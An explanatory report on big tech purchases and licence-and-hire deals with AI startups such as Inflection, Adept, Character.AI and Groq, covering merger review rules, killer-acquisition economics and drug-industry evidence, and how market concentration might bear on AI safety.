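# Big tech acquisitions of AI startups: effects on capability, competition and safety

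## What is an acquisition of an AI startup, and how could it affect safety?

An acquisition of an AI startup is a deal in which an established company takes over a young firm that works on artificial intelligence, or the parts of that firm it wants most. The best-known buyers are six large technology companies known collectively as big tech: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A few of the startups they buy are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Many more make chips, programming tools or applications.

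Competition authorities have long worried that purchases of this kind leave customers with fewer suppliers. In AI, they also raise a concern about safety, because each frontier developer decides largely for itself how to test its models, which safety research to fund and when to hold a model back. When a deal turns two developers into one, a single company makes these decisions instead of two. It is not obvious whether that makes AI more or less dangerous.

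### Four forms of deal

In a full purchase, the buyer acquires the whole company, including its staff, technology, contracts and debts. In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models and data, for an announced $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

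An acqui-hire is also a purchase of the company, but the buyer mainly wants the employees and often closes the startup soon afterwards. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI bought NextSlide, a startup about a year old that made presentation software (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*).

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer hires a startup's leaders and many of its staff and pays for a licence to use its technology. The buyer does not acquire the startup, which continues to exist legally. Nvidia made such a deal, worth $20 billion, with the chip designer Groq in December 2025.

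The last form is a minority investment, in which the larger company takes a stake too small to give it control. Such a stake can be a first step towards a purchase. Nvidia is an investor in Reflection AI, which makes open models, and by October 2026 the two companies were discussing a bigger investment or a takeover.

Competition lawyers often write "acqui-hire" when they mean a licence-and-hire deal, as McKee and Alhorr (2026) point out in *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, their account of a panel that the American Bar Association held in May 2026. Other writers call these deals "reverse acqui-hires" or "quasi-mergers".

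### Who buys, and what they get

Big tech companies bought startups in large numbers well before the present AI boom. Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, put the total at more than 950 by the end of 2021, with almost 70% of the purchases in the preceding ten years. (Their six buyers include IBM and leave out Nvidia, which was not yet the force it has since become.)

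AI laboratories now buy startups too. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is frontier models, began as startups themselves and took large investments from Microsoft and Amazon respectively. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. Anthropic considered a much larger purchase, of the Israeli startup Decart, which would have been its biggest deal yet (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn*). It completed its checks on the company and then ended the talks, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI*. By mid-October Amazon was in talks to buy Decart instead. Purchases by AI laboratories, like those by big tech companies, can therefore consolidate the field.

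Companies often buy AI startups for their people. Engineers who know how to train large models are scarce, and a startup already has a group of them who work well together. A buyer may also want data, customers, or a particular model or chip design that would take years to reproduce. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an example of buying customers. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, and they have put more than 3 million models on it, but its revenue is only about $150 million a year. Estrada (2026) calculated that Nvidia is paying about 86 times that revenue, and concluded that it is paying more for Hugging Face's position at the centre of open AI development than for its present business. Because of that position, Justice Department officials want to know whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised that the platform will stay open and that nobody will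 need Nvidia hardware to use it.

A buyer can also gain by weakening competition. Economists use the term "killer acquisition" for a deal meant to stop a competing product from being developed. Companies can have a similar motive for hiring staff. In talent hoarding, a company hires people partly to keep them from a rival, even where they would be more productive elsewhere. Mark Meador, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor" in a January 2026 speech that the law firm Proskauer summarised. It is hard to tell from outside whether a buyer wants the engineers or wants to eliminate a rival, because the contract may be identical in both cases.

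### Why startups sell

The need for computing power is a large part of why startups make these deals. Training a frontier model requires more of it than most startups can pay for out of sales, and the companies that own the big data centres are mostly the ones buying startups. At the panel that McKee and Alhorr describe, Laura-Lucia Richter of Google argued that many of the startups in these deals might not have had the resources to compete alone. Google is one of the main buyers, which is a reason to treat this claim with caution but does not refute it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had acknowledged in 2024 that partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI can give startups capital and computing power they need.

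The other pressure comes from investors. Venture capital funds put money into young companies in exchange for shares, and they make a return only when they can turn those shares into cash. They call this an exit, and it usually means selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling* (2026), from the data firm PitchBook, describes a sale as now the normal route for AI startups. A startup can also approach the buyer, as the head of Hugging Face did, according to Nvidia.

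People found and finance startups partly because they might later be able to sell them. A rule that blocked every acquisition would keep some companies independent but might prevent others from being founded.

### Merger review

In a merger review, a competition authority examines a deal and can block it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share this work, and the FTC describes the steps on its website. Companies planning a sufficiently large deal must notify both agencies before completing it, then wait, normally for 30 days, while one of the agencies does an initial review. If that agency wants more information, it sends a "second request" for internal documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and a further waiting period has passed, typically another 30 days.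 The agency can then allow the deal, negotiate conditions that would restore competition, or ask a federal court to stop it. Some companies abandon the deal once they learn that a challenge is likely.

A notification threshold determines which deals the agencies hear about in advance. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets the lowest threshold at $133.9 million for 2026. The duty to notify also depends on the size of the two companies, but only for deals between that figure and $535.5 million. The Hugging Face purchase is nearly a hundred times the lower figure, so it is clearly large enough to require notification.

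The US rules also require that a deal be a purchase of shares or assets. A licence-and-hire deal typically involves neither, so even a very expensive one may not require notification. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid notification (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The UK and the European Union have different rules, some of them more flexible.

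The authority reviewing a deal applies a legal test. In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Justia's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024) reproduces, forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The UK test, a "substantial lessening of competition", is nearly the same. In both countries, the authority has to compare what would probably happen with the deal to what would probably happen without it. It also needs a theory of harm, which is an account of how this particular deal would reduce competition.

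For two supermarket chains, the forecast can start from present sales. There is much less data for a nascent competitor, a young company with little or no market share that could become a serious rival. Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School said at the same panel that new companies, even highly innovative ones, fail so often that the harm from losing any one of them is hard to model convincingly.

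The test does not mention AI safety, but competition means more than low prices. In their 2023 merger guidelines (marked-up version in White & Case, 2023), the US agencies describe competition as rivalry that also leads businesses to improve quality, innovate and expand choice. The CMA (2021) likewise considers competition on quality and service. If customers choose between AI models partly on how safe they are, a merger that ends this rivalry lowers quality in a way that can count under competition law. The test is much harder to apply to a danger that falls on people who are not customers, and that customers neither notice nor pay to avoid.

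### Three links between a deal and its effect on safety

The claim that big tech's purchases make AI less safe is really three claims in a row, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. The deals remove independent competitors.
2. Removing them concentrates frontier capability and talent in fewer companies.
3. That concentration makes AI less safe, or reduces the variety of approaches to making it safe.

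Any one of these three claims can be false while the other two are true. Suppose every startup big tech bought had been a few months from running out of money. The deals would not have removed any company that was going to last. AI development might still be concentrated, and that might still be bad for safety, but the cause would be the price of computing power, and blocking the deals would not have helped. A minority investment may also leave the startup making its own decisions. However, a company that still exists in law is not necessarily a competitor. Stanciuc observes that Groq can survive, with a licence that leaves it free to deal with others, and still be unable to compete as it did before.

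Even if the deals do remove real competitors, capability and talent may not stay concentrated in the buyers, because people leave and new companies start. Stanton cited data showing that employees who arrive through acqui-hires are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than people the buyer hired directly. This is some evidence against lasting concentration, but it is weaker than it looks, because an engineer who moves from one tech giant to another does not make the field less concentrated. New startups may also fail to replace the acquired ones. Koski and colleagues found that after big tech companies bought into a product market, fewer new firms entered it and venture funding fell. Economists call such a market a kill zone. Koski and colleagues allow for a more benign explanation, in which investors simply conclude that the best target has already been bought.

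The third claim combines two ideas, safety competition and variety of safety approaches. Safety competition is rivalry in which developers gain customers, staff or public trust by being safer. Variety of safety approaches is the number of distinct methods or policies for making AI safe that are in use or under development, such as a way of training models, a programme of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) or a rule for when to stop development. Five developers could compete fiercely on safety while all relying on the same training method, and a single company with no rivals could run several unrelated safety programmes, with universities running more. Safety competition gives developers a reason to try harder, while variety offers some protection if one method has an unnoticed flaw, because systems that rely on another method may not share it.

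A merger might therefore harm one without affecting the other. It might also do some good by easing competition, which can push developers to hurry. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), the company dropped its promise to hold back some possibly dangerous work regardless of what others did, in cases where it thinks it is not well ahead of its rivals. Anthropic appears to have given up a precaution because rivals are close behind. But this is one company's policy, and it is weak evidence of how careful a developer with no close rivals would be.

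Officials and AI companies disagree about how competition affects AI safety. The European Union's chief antitrust enforcer says competition reduces the risk from AI, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, an accusation that a coordinated slowdown would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

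Finally, a deal can affect safety without reducing the number of frontier developers or noticeably concentrating AI talent. For example, a buyer might take over a ten-person startup that has an unusual method for checking what a model has learned, then assign all ten people to a commercial product. If nobody else was working on that method, the deal ends work on one approach to safety.

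## How do licence-and-hire deals work, and what happened to the startups?

Microsoft made the first of the large licence-and-hire deals in AI in March 2024, with Inflection AI. The public record of the deal is unusually full because a regulator, the CMA, reviewed the contracts. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (CMA, 2024) describes each contract, with the prices redacted.

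### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company trained its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other AI products. It used them for Pi, a free chatbot designed to be friendly and emotionally perceptive. Inflection had raised more than $1 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to Kazimirov's *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (2025), a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute. Microsoft was already an investor and had given the startup a line of credit.

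The deal announced on 19 March 2024 had five parts:

1. **A waiver.** Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claim over the hiring of its staff. This had to be in place before the rest could go ahead.
2. **Job offers.** Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost all of them accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
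3. **A licence.** Microsoft gained the right to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could sell the same rights to others.
4. **Credit.** Microsoft enlarged the line of credit and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
5. **Help with the handover.** Some of the people who had moved to Microsoft went on giving Inflection technical support for a transition period.

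Microsoft also obtained access to computing clusters as part of the arrangement.

Microsoft paid about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, according to *The Acqui-Hire Map*, a compilation of news coverage by the recruitment site Fast AI Startup Jobs. Early investors reportedly got back 1.5 times what they had put in and later ones 1.1 times, and they kept their shares in what was left of Inflection. These figures are hard to reconcile, because investors had put in more than $1 billion, and returning even 1.1 times that would take well over $650 million. Some of the return may have come from cash that Inflection had not yet spent.

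People close to the deal explain the licence differently. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Kazimirov thinks it was mainly a way to pay off Inflection's investors. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Microsoft could now train models with hundreds of billions of parameters because it had licensed Inflection's code. But he also compared training such models to alchemy, a skill that people pass on to one another. If that is right, Microsoft gained more from the people than from the code.

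Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to resign, that no minimum number had to accept, and that a few stayed or went elsewhere. It also said that Inflection kept Pi and could license its technology to anyone. Microsoft added that it had no reason to buy the whole company, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or brand.

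The CMA disagreed. It reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly, so intellectual property is worth little without a team to keep developing it. Microsoft had acquired a group with existing projects and shared ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of engineers individually. The employees' freedom to refuse is also a weaker argument than it sounds, because Inflection and its shareholders had already accepted money to let them go.

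Inflection had 12 employees at first after the deal, according to Fast AI Startup Jobs. It planned to make custom models for businesses and to offer its latest model, Inflection-2.5, through Microsoft's cloud, according to Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024). In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi, which White expected would save computing power without affecting many users, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). It released new models for business customers that autumn, as described in Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*, and also bought two small startups. By March 2025 White had told Tech Brew that Inflection would not compete to build systems with half a million chips or more, though it was still producing larger models than before.

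Inflection has since returned to consumer products. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced an improved Pi and a companion service for people going through changes such as becoming a parent. Both run on what the company calls "custom fine-tuned models", which could mean that either Inflection or another company trained the underlying models. Inflection no longer tries to compete at the frontier, but it has kept its product going for more than two years. It therefore seems unfair to call it a "zombie", as critics often call the startups left behind by these deals.

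The CMA cleared the deal, and evidence from early 2024 gives little reason to think Inflection would have become a serious rival without it. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits from UK users, with less than 5% of the total, and its traffic barely grew while that of many competitors rose. Its general abilities were comparable to those of many other chatbots, but competitors told the CMA that they did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat. No potential business customer could name a feature that made Inflection's models more attractive than established ones.

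This is good evidence that Pi was a weak product in the chatbot market of the time, but it is less informative about the team. The CMA compared the deal with conditions just before it, because nobody had proposed a different comparison. It did not assess what the same people might have built with another billion dollars, or at a company smaller than Microsoft.

### The deals that followed

Within five months Amazon and Google had made similar deals with other startups. In *Big Tech Looks To AI Startups To Secure Talent*, Louis Lehot (2025), a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, argues that big tech companies hired startups' teams because FTC scrutiny had kept the companies out of ordinary acquisitions since early 2021. As a result, he says, new AI startups could not find buyers and struggled to raise more money.

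This explains the timing of the first deals better than the timing of the later ones, because the largest deals came after Lina Khan, the FTC chair whom Lehot blames, left in early 2025. Speed is probably another attraction, since a buyer may want the engineers sooner than a merger review would allow. The buyer can also leave behind products it has no use for and some of the startup's legal liabilities.

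The table compares six deals. Most of the figures come from press reports collected by Kazimirov and Fast AI Startup Jobs, and the companies have confirmed few of them.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | Staff hired | Licence | Equity taken | What became of the startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all (about 70% in one account) | Non-exclusive | None | Still running Pi in July 2026 |
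| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed; one report of $25 million for the licence | About two-thirds | Non-exclusive | None | Four employees listed on LinkedIn by mid-2026 |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | About a quarter | Non-exclusive | None | Still running its chatbot service, on other developers' models |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.8 billion | Chief executive; share of staff unclear | None | 49% | A separate company, part-owned by Meta |
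| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About one in six | Non-exclusive | None | Sold to Cognition for about $250 million |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | About 90% | Non-exclusive | None | Still operating in September 2026, under its former finance chief |

Adept, which was building AI agents to carry out tasks in other software, fared worst. It had trained its own models for this, but after the deal it had too few engineers to keep them up to date. Amazon put Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and his team in charge of a new laboratory in San Francisco. The reported licence fee of $25 million is doubtful, because Adept had raised more than $400 million and Kazimirov cites a report that the fee would repay its investors.

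Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, lost a much smaller share of its staff. Google hired the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and 30 researchers from a staff of about 130. Both had built chatbots at Google before leaving because its caution frustrated them. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Character.AI stopped training its own models and began adapting free ones such as Meta's Llama.

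The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares in the company, which prepares training data for AI developers, instead of a licence. As in the other deals, the buyer hired the founder, Alexandr Wang, without taking over the company.

Who gets paid varies widely. Google spent $2.4 billion on Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers. About half went to investors and half to the roughly 40 people Google hired. Employees who had joined Windsurf in the previous year got nothing, according to Fast AI Startup Jobs. About 200 people stayed behind, and their future was unclear until Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what was left of Windsurf.

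Nvidia was more generous to Groq's staff. The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal sure looks like an acquisition* reports that those who moved received cash for the shares they had already earned and Nvidia stock for the rest, and that even staff with less than a year at Groq got a payout. Groq's shareholders were to receive about 85% of their money immediately and the remainder during 2026. They did about as well as they would have from a sale, and Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had invested, although Lehot wrote in August 2025 that deals of this kind do not return meaningful capital to investors.

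Reports of the Groq price differ by about $3 billion. On the day of the announcement, CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying the company outright for $20 billion, while a source told AFP that no sale had taken place. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) confirmed the price of about $20 billion but described the deal as a licence. Nvidia's annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The gap may come from the Nvidia stock that Groq's employees received for shares they had not yet earned, which accountants usually treat as pay for future work and leave out of the purchase price.

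In the same accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any specific asset. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, and goodwill includes the value of a ready-made team. So for accounting purposes Nvidia treated the deal as the purchase of a business, and the technology it licensed made up only about 15% of the price. Competition authorities use different definitions, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a simple technology licence.

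Smaller deals follow the same pattern. In August 2024 Amazon paid about $400 million to license technology from Covariant, a robotics startup, and hired its founders and a quarter of its staff. A whistleblower later told the FTC that Covariant existed only to collect the last payment. In January 2026 Google DeepMind hired the chief executive and seven engineers from Hume AI, a voice AI startup, and took a licence for an undisclosed sum.

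### Signs that a buyer removed a rival

A contract alone does not show a buyer's motive, so Kazimirov looked for signs of it in the circumstances and aftermath of the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals. An internal email about removing a threat would be better evidence, but large technology companies have taught their staff to be careful about what they write.

All three licences were non-exclusive, so the startups could still license their technology to the buyers' competitors. Buyers cite this in their defence, but Kazimirov gives them little credit for it because few companies will pay for a model that nobody is left to improve. The CMA reasoned in much the same way.

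A company that pays far more than a startup seems to be worth may also be paying to avoid competing with it later. Inflection's investors got little more than their money back, so there was no obvious premium. Google's payment valued Character.AI at about 2.5 times its 2023 valuation. That was generous if the company was failing but unremarkable if it was doing well, since venture investors hope to make ten times their money on a success.

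It also matters how closely the two companies' products compete. Google already had its own models and chatbot when it made the deal with Character.AI. Amazon had been offering its Titan models to cloud customers since 2023, before it hired Adept's team. Kazimirov places Amazon at the opposite extreme from Google, saying it had not released a foundation model before the hire, which overstates the contrast.

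Kazimirov puts the most weight on discontinued products. All three startups set out to build foundation models to compete with OpenAI's, and Kazimirov concludes that all three gave up. This is true of Character.AI, but Inflection released new models later in 2024, though it had stopped competing to build the largest ones. The startups dropped their own projects after losing the people who worked on them, whereas in an ordinary killer acquisition the buyer shuts the product down. Some of the startups might have dropped their projects anyway as costs rose.

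Even a discontinued product does not prove harm if the engineers achieve more in their new jobs. Amazon released its Nova models five months after the Adept deal, and Google released Gemini 2.0 four months after hiring Shazeer. But both companies already employed many AI researchers, and there is no good way to tell how much the new arrivals contributed.

Kazimirov ranks the three deals by risk to competition, with Google and Character.AI first, Microsoft and Inflection second, and Amazon and Adept last. The ranking is meant to help regulators decide where to look first. Kazimirov acknowledges that each of the signs is ambiguous, and does not claim to have proved that any of the three buyers intended to remove a rival.

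The same signs give mixed results for the later deals. The Groq deal looks worrying on price and on how close the two companies' products were. Nvidia paid between 2.5 and 2.9 times Groq's valuation of a few months earlier, which SightsIn Plus put at $6.9 billion. Groq designed chips for inference, the running of AI models after training, and Nvidia sells chips for the same purpose. However, Nvidia used the licence to introduce a product under the Groq name, as The Energy Mag reported. A buyer that only wanted to stop a competing chip would have had no reason to do that. The deal may still have left customers with one fewer independent supplier.

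Windsurf's product also survived, and its buyer, Cognition, is outside big tech. The deal therefore looks less like the removal of a rival than the Character.AI deal does, even though Google also makes AI tools for programmers. Much of Windsurf's value seems to have left with its leaders, since Google paid almost ten times as much for about 40 people and a licence as Cognition paid for everything else. But Cognition probably got a bargain, because it was buying from a company in trouble.

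The signs are of little use for judging the Scale AI deal, because Scale was a supplier to AI developers and not a competitor of Meta's. Meta's price valued the whole company at about $30 billion, and Scale stayed in business. The possible harm is instead to other AI developers that bought data from Scale. They now had to deal with a company that a rival partly owned, and they might reasonably worry about revealing their plans to it.

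### Would the startups have survived alone?

Buyers and sellers often defend these deals by saying that the startup was running out of money. This is most convincing for Adept, which had raised over $400 million but released no product to the public in more than two years. Two of its four founders had left within a year. Kazimirov, who is generally suspicious of these deals, accepts that joining a larger company may have been "a necessary evil" for Adept. But Amazon thought the team good enough to lead its own work on foundation models, so a smaller company might also have wanted them.

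Character.AI's case is harder to judge. Both sides said that training advanced models had become too expensive. The startup had raised only $193 million, so it probably could not have kept up with Google and OpenAI for long. But its consumer service had a large and loyal audience. Monthly users fell from a peak of about 28 million to about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Fast AI Startup Jobs. The loss of the founders may have contributed, but Character.AI also barred under-18s from open-ended chats during the period, which would have reduced its numbers under any management. The deal most likely ended a weak attempt to build frontier models and left behind a viable chatbot company.

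Windsurf, at least, can be compared with Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a competing tool for programmers. Anysphere stayed independent for almost a year longer, until the much larger SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in stock in June 2026. An independent company in Windsurf's market could evidently become very valuable. But Cursor may have been the better product, and we can't infer from one success how Windsurf would have done on its own.

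Lack of money is least plausible as an explanation for Groq, given its valuation only months before. Nvidia relies on other arguments. A spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed", and the company can point to the non-exclusive licence and to the engineers' freedom to leave for other employers, as Stanciuc notes. Another chipmaker could therefore license the same designs, but it would have trouble finding anyone at Groq to help it use them, since about nine in ten of the staff now work for Nvidia. For the same reason, Groq's performance since the deal is almost no evidence of whether it could have taken business from Nvidia with its team intact.

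## When does it pay a company to buy a rival and shut its product down?

Shutting down a startup's product is profitable for a buyer only under certain conditions, which help to show which AI deals deserve suspicion. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) sets out these conditions in an economic model and tests the model on the drug industry. It uses "killer acquisition" only for deals in which the buyer ends the startup's product. Other writers use the term for any purchase that removes a competitive constraint, as *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) points out. The narrow meaning is easier to test, because outsiders can often see whether a buyer has dropped a product.

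### A worked example

Suppose one company, the incumbent, sells the only product in a market and earns 100 from it. A startup has a half-finished competing product that would cost another 30 to complete. If the startup completes it, the incumbent's earnings fall to 50 and the startup earns 40. A single owner would earn 120 from selling both products.

The startup would finish the product, because it would spend 30 to earn 40. On its own, then, the startup is worth 10.

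The incumbent would not finish the new product if it owned it. Finishing it would cost 30 but add only 20 to the 100 the incumbent already earns, because many of the new product's buyers would otherwise have bought the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

But the incumbent still has a strong reason to buy the startup. If it doesn't, the startup will finish the product and the incumbent will lose 50. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 50 for a company worth 10, and any price between those figures leaves both sides better off.

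| What happens | Earnings from the products | Cost of finishing | Left for the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The startup finishes the product and competes | 50 + 40 = 90 | 30 | 60 |
| The incumbent buys the startup and finishes the product | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| The incumbent buys the startup and shelves the product | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The companies do best when the incumbent shelves the rival's product. This is also the worst outcome for customers, who are left with one product and no competition to keep its price down.

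The result reverses if the two products serve different customers. The incumbent then earns 100 whatever the startup does, and an owner of both products earns 140. Finishing the new product costs 30 and adds 40 for either owner, so either would finish it. The incumbent has no sales to protect and would pay at most 10 for the startup, so it has no particular reason to buy. If it could finish the product for 20, it would pay up to 20, and the deal would save money without removing any competition.

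When the products overlap, shelving the startup's product pays only if finishing it would cost between 20 and 40. Above 40, the startup would abandon it on its own. Below 20, the incumbent would still want to buy the startup but would then launch the product, so customers would get both products, with one owner setting both prices.

The full model allows for the chance that development fails. A large company may be better at getting a product to market, which makes it more willing to continue. In the example, success is worth 40 to the startup and 20 to the incumbent, so the incumbent would have to be more than twice as likely to succeed to have a stronger incentive to continue than the startup.

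An incumbent has less reason to shelve a startup's product when it already has several rivals. The product would take sales from all of those rivals too, so the incumbent would lose less by launching it. If the incumbent shelves the product, it pays the whole price of the startup, while its rivals share the benefit of keeping the product off the market.

### Evidence from drug companies

Drug development is a good place to test the model because each drug goes through a standard series of trials, and commercial databases track its progress even when the owner changes. Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects belonged to companies that were later taken over.

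A project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same condition in the same biological way. For example, two drugs for high blood pressure overlap if both block calcium channels, but not if only one does. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped in this way.

For each project and year, the researchers looked for signs of development, such as a new trial or patent application. After a purchase, projects whose buyers had a competing drug showed such signs in 13.4% of years, a rate 23.4% lower than the 17.5% for projects whose buyers had none. The two groups had progressed at similar rates before the purchase. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped for good, with little sign of delays.

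As the model predicts, the fall was large in markets with few existing drugs and statistically undetectable in more crowded ones. The researchers also expected buyers to shelve fewer drugs when the patents on their own drugs were about to expire, since cheap generics would soon take those drugs' profits anyway. They found some support for this, but the sample was small and the result appeared in only one of two versions of the analysis.

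"Killer Acquisitions" estimates how common these deals are by assuming that some buyers with overlapping products shelve every project immediately, and that the rest behave like buyers with no overlap. For the average development rate to drop from 17.5% to 13.4%, 23.4% of the overlapping deals must be killer acquisitions. Overlapping deals were 22.7% of the total, so killer acquisitions made up 5.3% of all acquisitions. Using projects that nobody bought as the comparison raises the estimate to 7.4%. The two estimates amount to between 46 and 63 deals a year.

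Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate conservative, partly because a buyer might keep a project going for a while before shutting it down. But they also count the entire gap as deliberate, so the true share is lower if part of the gap has an innocent cause. Either way, the effect on the whole industry is modest. They calculate that without the loss from overlapping deals, about 13 more projects would continue each year, a rise of 4.3%.

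Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats a rare seizure disorder in infants. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. After the FTC took action, Questcor's parent company agreed in 2017 to pay $100 million and give up the rights, according to the lawyers Kristen Limarzi and Harry Phillips in the essay collection *Killer Acquisitions* (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2020).

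### Deals just below the notification threshold

Buyers who know that a deal would worry regulators have a reason to keep it small enough to avoid notification. Cunningham and colleagues looked at deals within 5% of the US notification threshold that usually applies to drug startups, which was $200 million in 2000 and has risen since. Deals between companies with overlapping products clustered just below the threshold, while other deals did not. Only 1.8% of the drugs in deals just below the threshold ever reached the market, compared with 9.1% just above it. The researchers repeated the comparison around an arbitrary figure and found no such difference.

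Companies outside the drug industry do this too. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the US reporting thresholds, and buyers' prices and profit margins rose afterwards. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) studied unreported purchases of listed companies, where the parties have little room to manipulate the price. Both the buyers and their competitors then spent less on research than they did after reported mergers.

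The largest AI deals are worth billions of dollars, so their buyers could not have avoided notification by lowering the price slightly, though they might have avoided it by licensing the startup's technology and hiring its staff instead. Smaller AI purchases can also go unreported because US rules for some deals depend on the book value of a company's assets, which leaves out most technology that the company developed itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that hundreds of deals a year go unreported for this reason, mostly in drugs and technology.

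### Do buyers simply recognise weak projects sooner?

A company that already makes a blood-pressure drug may use that expertise to realise sooner than other buyers that a newly acquired one is not going to work. EI's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* makes this objection, and adds that the study it criticises mostly measures development activity, when what matters to patients is whether a drug reaches the market. Buyers with overlapping drugs might stop more projects early and still launch just as many drugs.

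Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations:

- **Choosing the best of several projects.** A buyer might keep a startup's most promising drug and drop the others. But the fall was larger among startups that had only one drug.
- **Buying failing companies cheaply.** Overlapping buyers paid about as much as other buyers did.
- **Reusing the technology.** The buyers' later drugs were no more similar chemically to the ones they had shelved, and their patents were no more likely to cite them.
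- **Hiring the scientists.** Only 22% of the startups' inventors went to work for the buyer. Those who did filed about 30% fewer patents than before, while the patents of those who went elsewhere fell by less than 10%.

Ornaghi and Cassi (2026) found in *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* that drug inventors produced fewer patents after an acquisition, including those who stayed. This weakens the argument that buyers shelve drugs to put the scientists to better use.

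None of these four tests fully answers EI's objection. A buyer could pay full price for a startup's only drug in good faith and discover its weakness six months later. The pattern across markets is better evidence, because an expert buyer should spot a bad drug just as quickly in a crowded market, yet the fall appears only where competition is weak. Expertise also doesn't explain why overlapping deals bunch below the notification threshold. At least some of the shelving therefore looks deliberate, though it is hard to say how much. EI itself calls the evidence "strong suggestive, but not definitive".

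Later research has not settled the matter. In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025) found that acquired drug projects were more likely to reach the market than others, and that small companies' drugs did better when the buyer was large. The researchers, who work for the consultancy Cornerstone Research, suggest that large companies supply money and experience that small ones lack. Some killer acquisitions could still occur alongside these results, because most deals involve no overlap and could easily outweigh the few that end a project. Large companies may also be better at choosing projects that will succeed, which would raise their success rate even if they contributed nothing afterwards.

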